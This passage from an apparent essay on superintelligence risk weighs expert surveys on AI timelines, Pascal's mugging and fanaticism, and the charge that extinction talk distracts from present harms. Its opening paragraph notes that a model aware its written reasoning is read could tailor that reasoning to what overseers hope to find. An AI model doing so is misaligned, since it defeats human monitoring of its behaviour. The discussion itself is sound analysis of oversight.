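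The researchers could see the models' suspicions only because the models wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language. One of Barnett's supporters had predicted that language models would help by making machines think in words people can read. The method works only if the written reasoning accurately records what determines the model's behaviour, but a machine that understood people well enough to know they were reading its reasoning would also know what they hoped to find there.

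## The objection that superintelligence is too far off to matter

Mitchell, Brooks and Davis argued about how a very intelligent machine would behave. Many AI researchers thought it was too early to ask, because nobody would build one for decades, if ever. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, but critics and defenders still disagreed about when one would come, and both sides said the experts agreed with them.

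### The survey behind *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book drew on a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. They defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to exist. They also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

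| Group | Answered | Even chance by (median) | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
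| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The 31 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share of experts who expected one. It depends heavily on who answered. Attendees of the conferences on general intelligence gave 72 of the 170 replies, and such attendees tend to believe that general AI is worth pursuing now. Those respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent among the most cited authors.

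The survey's best evidence comes from the most cited authors, but only 29 of them replied. Muehlhauser relied on their answers when he wrote in his World Economic Forum article that AI scientists strongly expected such machines this century.

People who thought the subject foolish may also have ignored the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to fill it in and called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply agreed with Dreyfus. They advised readers to treat the results with some caution.

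### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, thought that the people who really knew the field would say something different. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent:

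- In the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- Never: 25 per cent

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Of the fellows who replied, 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come.
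2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. People do not regard something beyond the foreseeable horizon as a threat.
4. So few experts regard superintelligence as a threat.

Russell was one of the 80 and had answered "more than 25 years", yet he was warning the public about superintelligence, which made him a counterexample to the third premise. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

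They also argued that the two surveys agreed on dates. The most cited authors had given even odds of *human-level* machines by 2050, and only even odds that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years after that. Most people with such views would tick "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Etzioni's question also allowed only one answer, which hid a good deal of worry. A fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked the same box as one who expected it to take a thousand years.

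The two surveys agree less closely on "never". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents gave that answer, while only about 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's said that human-level machines would never become even 50 per cent likely. The questions concerned different machines, so the answers may not conflict, but readers of Bostrom's figures would have had little reason to expect so many flat denials. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline also overstates the result, since a person can name a likely date for something without thinking it inevitable.

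Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, apologising for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge the risk from data. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off.

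He may not have firmly believed in that step. The online magazine Inverse reported that he considered it reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a time frame of fifty or a hundred years or more. He objected to people speaking as though it were urgent.

### How long preparation takes

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gave the objection its most famous form when he compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. As an argument, it needs a premise that its supporters seldom stated:

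1. Superintelligence is decades away or more.
2. People who start preparing later will still have enough time.
3. So nobody needs to work on the problem now.

Russell attacked the second premise. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison, since nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought it was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

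The latest safe date to start preparing for superintelligence is its arrival date minus the time preparation takes. In 2016, someone who expected superintelligence in 2066 could wait thirty years to start if preparation would take twenty, but was already ten years late if it would take sixty. MIRI made the same point in its reply to Brooks, arguing that it would be little comfort to learn that general AI was 200 years away if safe general AI was 250 years away.

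Uncertainty about when human-level machines will arrive makes waiting riskier. Among the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2024. If preparation takes ten years, anyone who believed that figure in 2014 and decided to wait accepted about a one in ten chance that the machines would arrive before people were ready.

But the asteroid comparison leaves out the best reason for waiting. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its size, so engineers know what they have to deflect. In 2014 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would be made of or how its makers would train it, so early work might have addressed the wrong kind of machine. Some of it did, including Bensinger's assumption that a machine would get its goal before it could understand words. This is a reason to spend less on early research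 than on deflecting an asteroid, but not a reason to spend nothing, since one purpose of early research is to find out how hard the problem is.

### Brooks and the impossibility claim

Brooks was among the most confident that AI was far off. In 2014 he wrote that people would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. He reasoned from the history of flight. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers had helped, but the researchers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling wings. He expected general intelligence to need the same slow accumulation of understanding, and thought more computing power alone would not be enough.

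Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. The forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and people just guess. Sotala replied in a comment that it was odd to say this and then say in the next paragraph that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. If nobody knows, it might come late or soon. MIRI added that somebody in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would exist within sixty years, but had no grounds for saying confidently that they were centuries away.

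A few researchers seemed to go further and say that superintelligence would never come. Russell objected to the AI100 panel's remark that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. He said he knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and he compared the remark to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel had given no argument, and he could not imagine what evidence would show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a brain. He suspected that the panel was defending its field against a perceived attack.

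Russell was right about the missing argument, but he probably read too much into a clumsy sentence about robots in films, because Brooks, who sat on the panel, thought human-level AI was possible in principle. The view that it is impossible was also not as new as Russell made it sound. Müller and Bostrom obtained and published votes from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, where 50 of 123 people said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed said much the same about superintelligence.

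Dafoe and Russell warned against such confidence with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected include many that expected AI too soon. Together, these examples suggest that experts' confidence about distant technology deserves little weight, whether they expect it soon or never.

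### The later surveys and their critics

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has since surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and compares them with one from 2016. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. The last two surveys were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

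The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, the forecast moved to 2116. Individual answers varied even more. Writing about the 2016 survey, Slate Star Codex noted that several experts were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 per cent chance or less by 2100. Claims that the experts expect superintelligence at a particular time, near or far, therefore rely on some of these answers and disregard others that contradict them.

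Critics doubted whether survey respondents were typical of AI researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warned that the least speculative researchers might think the whole issue stupid and not return the form, as Dreyfus had done. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 replied. To limit the problem, they had offered $50 and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Only about 8 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when advanced AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the results. However, researchers in industry were much less likely to reply than those in universities.

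Ananya Karanam of University College London described a rival survey, in which a team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. She said that their answers differed greatly from the warnings of "doomers". People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher might name misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey for an outcome as bad as extinction. In *FAQ*, a post answering critics of her methods, Grace also points out that the larger rival survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

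Grace's team showed researchers Russell's argument about incomplete objectives and asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI. In 2016, as Slate Star Codex reported, 63 per cent said that it was less valuable or much less valuable, so most agreed with Ng that the problem could wait, even though many of them took it seriously. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that this share had fallen to 30 per cent, while 31 per cent thought the work more valuable.

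### What has happened since

When Inverse reported Etzioni's views, AI systems routinely failed a science test for eighth-graders. By mid-2025, models could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed about eighty years earlier.

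Respondents to the 2023 survey expected that, by around the middle of the century, an AI could take a list of famous unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one with no further human input. They expected an AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about twenty years earlier.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can break down, with part of an idealised fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the work took 88 hours and the computing cost several million dollars. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several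 years. Williams reports that on 20 November Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Researchers have not always been too cautious. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved later for 15. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check each step of a proof. A machine that can settle the Navier–Stokes problem may still be unable to run a company or wire a house. The result therefore shows that experts badly misjudged one difficult ability, but it does not show that superintelligence has nearly arrived.

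Brooks's lizard forecast is harder to judge because it concerned intentions, and a proof does not show whether the system that found it has any. But his doubt about computing power looks mistaken. When Grace and colleagues asked what had driven the previous decade's progress in AI, respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced it the most.

Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, machines that formulate their own learning problems, and success in limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought machines would pass the full Turing test too late for it to serve as a warning. This position is more careful than the one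 in his survey article because it specifies what evidence should change people's minds. But the signs help only if they leave enough time to prepare, so the plan still depends on how long preparation takes.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task, assuming that science continues without major disruption. That is 21 years after 2026, less than the 25 years Etzioni set as the limit of the foreseeable future. The researchers answered before AI had settled either the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis, so some of them may now expect such machines sooner.

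That milestone falls short of superintelligence, and one can reasonably doubt that it will arrive on time. But anyone who concludes that the control problem can wait also needs a reason to think it can be solved quickly. In the 2023 survey, 57 per cent of researchers thought the problem Russell described was harder than other problems in AI, and 13 per cent thought it was easier.

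## The charge that tiny probabilities are multiplied by huge numbers

Some defenders of superintelligence research argued that the research deserved support even if it was very unlikely to help. They said that so many future lives depend on the outcome that a tiny chance of improving it outweighs any good a person could do today. Critics answered that this reasoning would justify almost anything.

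The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one in ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Few people object to choosing by expected value at that scale, but it leads to strange decisions when the probability is tiny and the value is enormous.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The fourth arrow makes the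 number far larger still.

Almost anyone would assume the stranger is lying, but 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by any probability a person could write down hardly reduces it. Yudkowsky had in mind a theory of reasoning in which a hypothesis becomes less probable the more information it takes to describe. A few extra symbols can multiply the number of victims enormously while lowering the probability much less. An AI that reasoned this way might neglect the whole Earth because of a threat someone made as a joke. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he asked readers for a solution.

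One reader asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. If the two possibilities cancel out, there is no reason to pay. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the two do not cancel exactly. With numbers this large, even a tiny difference would determine whether to pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the puzzle as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. He offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal sensibly answers that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 10¹⁸ extra happy days:

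10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He might have kept it if he had continued to lower the probability as the promised reward grew, but he would have needed a reason to lower it fast enough.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom recommended paying, but critics thought that people who worried about AI had fallen for the trick. Evans (2015) wrote in *The Great AI Swindle* that it is easy to get the desired result by inventing billions of future people, who might exist only in software. He thought the argument flattered those who made it and brought them money. Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint about grandiosity a year later.

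### Where the huge numbers came from

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many lives the reachable universe could support. He imagined a civilisation that surrounds stars with solar collectors and uses the energy to run computers, which he estimated could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations before the stars burned out. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁷ over a hundred years. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives, the figure that *Superintelligence 8* reports.

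Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes that no other civilisation has claimed the stars and that a simulated person's life counts as a human life. If Searle was right that a program cannot be conscious, those lives would contain no experiences. Bostrom also estimated about 10³⁵ lives for people living on planets, so the total would still be enormous.

In the book, the figure shows what humanity could lose. In a 2013 article on existential risk, Bostrom multiplied a similar figure by a tiny probability. He took an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, gave it a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his figures multiply out to 10³⁰. His conclusion is the same with either number, and its insensitivity to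 a ten-billion-fold difference is one reason to distrust this way of arguing.

The same article has a more modest version without space travel or simulated minds. If Earth can support 10¹⁶ more lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁸ of them on average. Thorstad quotes this version at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates become inflated.

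Thorstad's first criticism concerns cumulative risk. A billion people living for a billion years would make up those 10¹⁶ lives, but humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Even with a risk of one in ten million per century, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of doing so. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for all existential risks over the next hundred years, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries. Anyone who believes both that the present danger is great and that the future is vast must therefore expect the danger to fall sharply and stay low. Ord hoped for this and called it existential security.

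### A weekend at Google

The best-known version of the charge came from the journalist Dylan Matthews. In summer 2015 he attended a conference at Google's California offices on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. He sympathised with the movement, but in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) he reported that several people there had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. He also heard the argument that an infinitesimal increase in the odds that 10⁵² future people will exist would save more lives than fighting poverty ever could.

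Matthews replied with an example, which Ball (2021) reproduces in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. A wizard says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. By the reasoning Matthews had heard, you should pay even if you are almost certain the wizard is a fraud.

He also argued that nobody could know such probabilities well enough, and called them "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an astronomical number of lives on average. But it might cut the risk by only about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save less than a trillionth of a life.

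Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, answered that 10⁻⁶⁶, the probability Matthews had suggested for the donation, is far too small to be a sensible guess. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite then hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, a presidential election ends in a tie, and he wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than Matthews's figure.

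Matthews's smaller number was absurd, but that does not show that the larger one is right. Alexander also said that the movement rarely relied on Pascal's mugging, yet he argued that Bostrom's calculation fails only with very implausible numbers, which is also true of the mugger's offer. Alexander did not fully follow the arithmetic himself. He gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk and called this a "sanity-preserving exception" that he could not justify.

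Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, denied that the probability was tiny. Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence would give it power. Carey argued that someone deeply uncertain about such claims should put their probability nearer to 50 per cent than to 10⁻¹⁵. This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but it leaves open what a donor's $1,000 would achieve. A commenter who had also been at the conference defended Matthews on this point and confirmed that people there had used the reasoning he described.

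Matthews had also suggested that more AI research might bring the disaster closer. If so, a donor must subtract the chance of doing harm from the chance of doing good, and a large number of future lives magnifies the result, whether it is good or bad. Carey answered that much of the work was political or strategic, and that it would be odd if all of it increased the danger.

In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism rejected the remark about poverty. They wrote that people focused on AI were a minority in the movement, and that reducing poverty has lasting benefits, such as better education and less conflict. The second point weakens the conference-goers' argument more than Hutchinson and her colleague spelled out. If reducing poverty improves humanity's chances of survival even slightly, that is also worth an astronomical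 number of future lives, so the huge number alone cannot show that AI research is the better cause.

Matthews suspected self-interest as well, since computer scientists had concluded that the best way to save the world was computer science. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, replied that the view's early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers. The complaint about poverty has lasted longer. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, describes poverty as "a rounding error" to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future.

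### Two calculations

The charge is true of some arguments for worrying about AI but not others. The table compares a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵⁸ future lives with a 3 per cent chance that AI kills the eight billion people alive now.

| | Future lives | People alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10⁻²⁰ | 3% |
| Lives at stake | 10⁵⁸ | 8 billion |
| Expected lives | 10³⁸ | 240 million |
| If the probability is a thousand times smaller | 10³⁵ | 240,000 |
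| If only people alive now count | less than a billionth of one life | 240 million |

Evidence hardly matters in the calculation about future lives, which Matthews's wizard could also use. Even if a critic showed that the probability was a thousand times too high, the result would still exceed the number of people alive by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

The calculation about people alive now does not depend on future generations, and evidence can change its result. If someone showed that the risk was a thousand times smaller, the expected loss would fall from 240 million lives to 240,000, and other causes might deserve more attention. People often take precautions against a 3 per cent chance of death. A critic of this version has to argue that the risk is much lower than 3 per cent, and the mugging puzzle gives no reason to think so.

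### How Ord reached one in ten

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about one in ten over the next century. An online discussion, *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, quotes part of his explanation. He started from the view of AI experts, who he believed gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. He then argued that nobody should be shocked if such machines took control of the future, especially as researchers were finding it hard to give them human values. These odds imply that he put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five if such machines arrive.

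Surveys of researchers roughly support the first of these numbers. The one in five is Ord's own judgement. He could not have calculated it from past cases, because people have never built such a machine, so Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers applies to Ord too. Critics disagreed about whether Ord's figure was too high or too low, and the online discussion began with someone asking why it was so much lower than those of MIRI's researchers.

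Ord said that his estimates gave only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a risk of about 3 to 30 per cent. Someone who rejects that range as guesswork still has to decide how much to worry, and treating the risk as zero is also a guess. Anyone who puts the chance at one in a million is claiming to know a great deal about a technology that nobody has built. In true-or-false quizzes, people who gave themselves a one in a million chance of being wrong were wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

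This is a reason to distrust extreme confidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is as high as 10 per cent. Ord argues, in the chapter reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a very small one, such as the risk from asteroids. He is right unless the speculative estimate is so far off that the well-established risk is actually the larger one.

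Ord's figure also cannot simply replace the 3 per cent in the table. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. And if the catastrophe came near the end of the century, most of its victims would have been born after 2020. The chance that AI kills the people alive now is therefore lower than Ord's one in ten, though by his reasoning it could still be a few per cent.

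### What one donation can do

Even if a risk is large, one person may be able to do little about it. Suppose the risk is 3 per cent, and a billion dollars of research would cut it by a hundredth, to 2.97 per cent. On average that saves 2.4 million of the people alive now, at about $417 each. If the research cuts the risk by only a ten-thousandth, to 2.9997 per cent, it saves 24,000 people at nearly $42,000 each. A malaria charity that could save a life for $5,000 would be a worse use of money in the first case and a better one in the second. A donor therefore needs to know how much the research would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from Ord's estimate or the number of future people.

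The probability becomes tiny again when one person gives $1,000 towards the billion. In the more favourable case, the chance that this donation prevents the catastrophe is about one in 3.3 billion. Multiplying that chance by eight billion lives gives an expected 2.4 lives saved, so the donation looks worthwhile even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

Defenders compared acting on a tiny probability of a huge payoff to voting. Carey quotes Robert Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of changing the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning just because it combined a low probability with a high payoff. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly compares work on existential risk to voting.

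A campaign volunteer has little chance of changing an election result because many people share the work, but together they may well change it. But if a million people each gave Pascal's mugger five dollars, they would be no more likely to save anyone than if one person paid, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't. AI research resembles a campaign if each project adds a little to the chance of success. It is closer to the mugging if the whole approach is probably useless, since all the donations would then fail together. Campaigners can also estimate their chances from past elections, while AI researchers have no past cases of superintelligence to use.

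### Whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a certain but modest good. Most people find this hard to accept, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed, in a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values, that every alternative has a serious drawback.

Suppose you can save a million lives for certain. Someone offers you a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten million instead, which seems better. More offers follow, each with ten times as many lives and 99.9 per cent of the previous chance, and each seems better than the one before. If you accept them all, after about 46,000 offers you have given up a million certain lives for a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of saving far more.

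You can accept the final gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. You can refuse one of the offers along the way, which they call timid, but then you turn down ten times as many lives to avoid a very slightly higher chance of failure. Or you can say that each offer is better than the last but deny that the final one is better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

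Bradley Monton preferred to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. This defeats the mugger, but somebody has to choose the cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled one and admits that some arbitrariness remains. A cut-off also gives odd results when many people each contribute a little. If the cut-off is one in a billion, each of the million donors in the research example should ignore their chance of one in 3.3 billion and keep their money, even though together they could have saved 2.4 million lives on average. The donors could avoid this by judging their gifts as a group, but then they need a rule for who belongs to the group.

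Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism, arguing that rejecting it has worse implications. One way to avoid fanaticism is to set a limit on how much value the world can contain, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches the limit. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how much value already exists, including the value of lives in ancient Egypt. A donor would therefore have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, which seems absurd.

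Accepting fanaticism leaves people open to muggers, even those who claim no magical powers. In Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the very small chance that an everyday action affects humanity's survival.

The conference-goers who told Matthews that an infinitesimal chance was enough have to settle this dispute, because they need a reason to fund AI research that would not also oblige them to buy the stranger a drink. Someone who worries about AI because they think it has a few per cent chance of killing people alive today can leave the dispute unsettled.

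## The charge that the books distract from present harms

Dylan Matthews had complained that talk of extinction drew donors away from poverty. Researchers who studied AI's effects on society argued that such talk also drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, and that the books made the people it hurt easier to overlook. Most of these researchers spent little time on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

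### What the critics had in mind

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the charge in June 2016 in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing a distraction from the racism and sexism that engineers were building into machine-learning systems. The loudest voices on superintelligence, she noted, were affluent white men. Perhaps their biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator", she wrote, but people who already faced discrimination had more immediate ones. Maciej Cegłowski ended a talk that year with a similar appeal, which MIRI answered.

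In October Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo developed the case in the *Nature* article "There is a blind spot in AI research". They wrote that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, but that researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. They thought hypothetical cases, especially superintelligence, had dominated public debate. They asked governments, foundations and companies to fund studies of how a system affects everyone involved, at every stage from its conception to its regulation.

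Crawford and Calo gave the example of software that many American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The company that made the software kept its method secret, so a defendant had little chance of finding out what had gone wrong. Crawford and Calo also described a tool that the Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the police became more likely to target the people it identified, but that the tool did not reduce crime.

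Other critics put more weight on surveillance or corporate power. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, says in *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in big technology firms. Leslie, who wanted AI's "triumphalist creators" reined in, praised Russell's account of how people misuse AI and did not accuse him of neglecting present harms. He complained instead that Russell had neglected AI's present benefits, such as help with detecting disease and responding to disasters.

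### What would have to be true

The charge combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Attention, money and lawmakers' time for AI are limited | The total hardly changes when a new worry about AI appears |
| Concern about extinction takes them away from present harms | News coverage, grants or laws dealing with present harms fall below what they would otherwise have been |
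| Companies gain from the shift | Companies face weaker rules on the products they already sell |

The millions of dollars and multitude of conferences Crawford cites show that superintelligence attracted resources, but not that those resources would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. Someone who gave $1,000 to MIRI in 2016 might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets, in which case the gift took no money from the study of biased software. A frightening story about AI might also make people more curious about everything else AI does.

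### A test of public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, provide the most direct test of this charge. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, about 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

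Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. In every group of the largest experiment, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it even raised their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points.

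One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

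*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a defender of work on existential risk, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also pointed out that Hoes had called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias probably ran the other way. That makes the finding more credible, but the study only measured opinions a few minutes after participants read some headlines. Participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with one budget has to choose, and the study didn't test what either would do. Participants also rated the impact of catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity, and suggests that the scale measured their priorities only roughly.

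Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In their tests, concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, Bostrom's story distracts the public less than the critics feared, and people who want the public to worry about superintelligence may do better to start with the harms Crawford wanted to discuss.

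### Money and law

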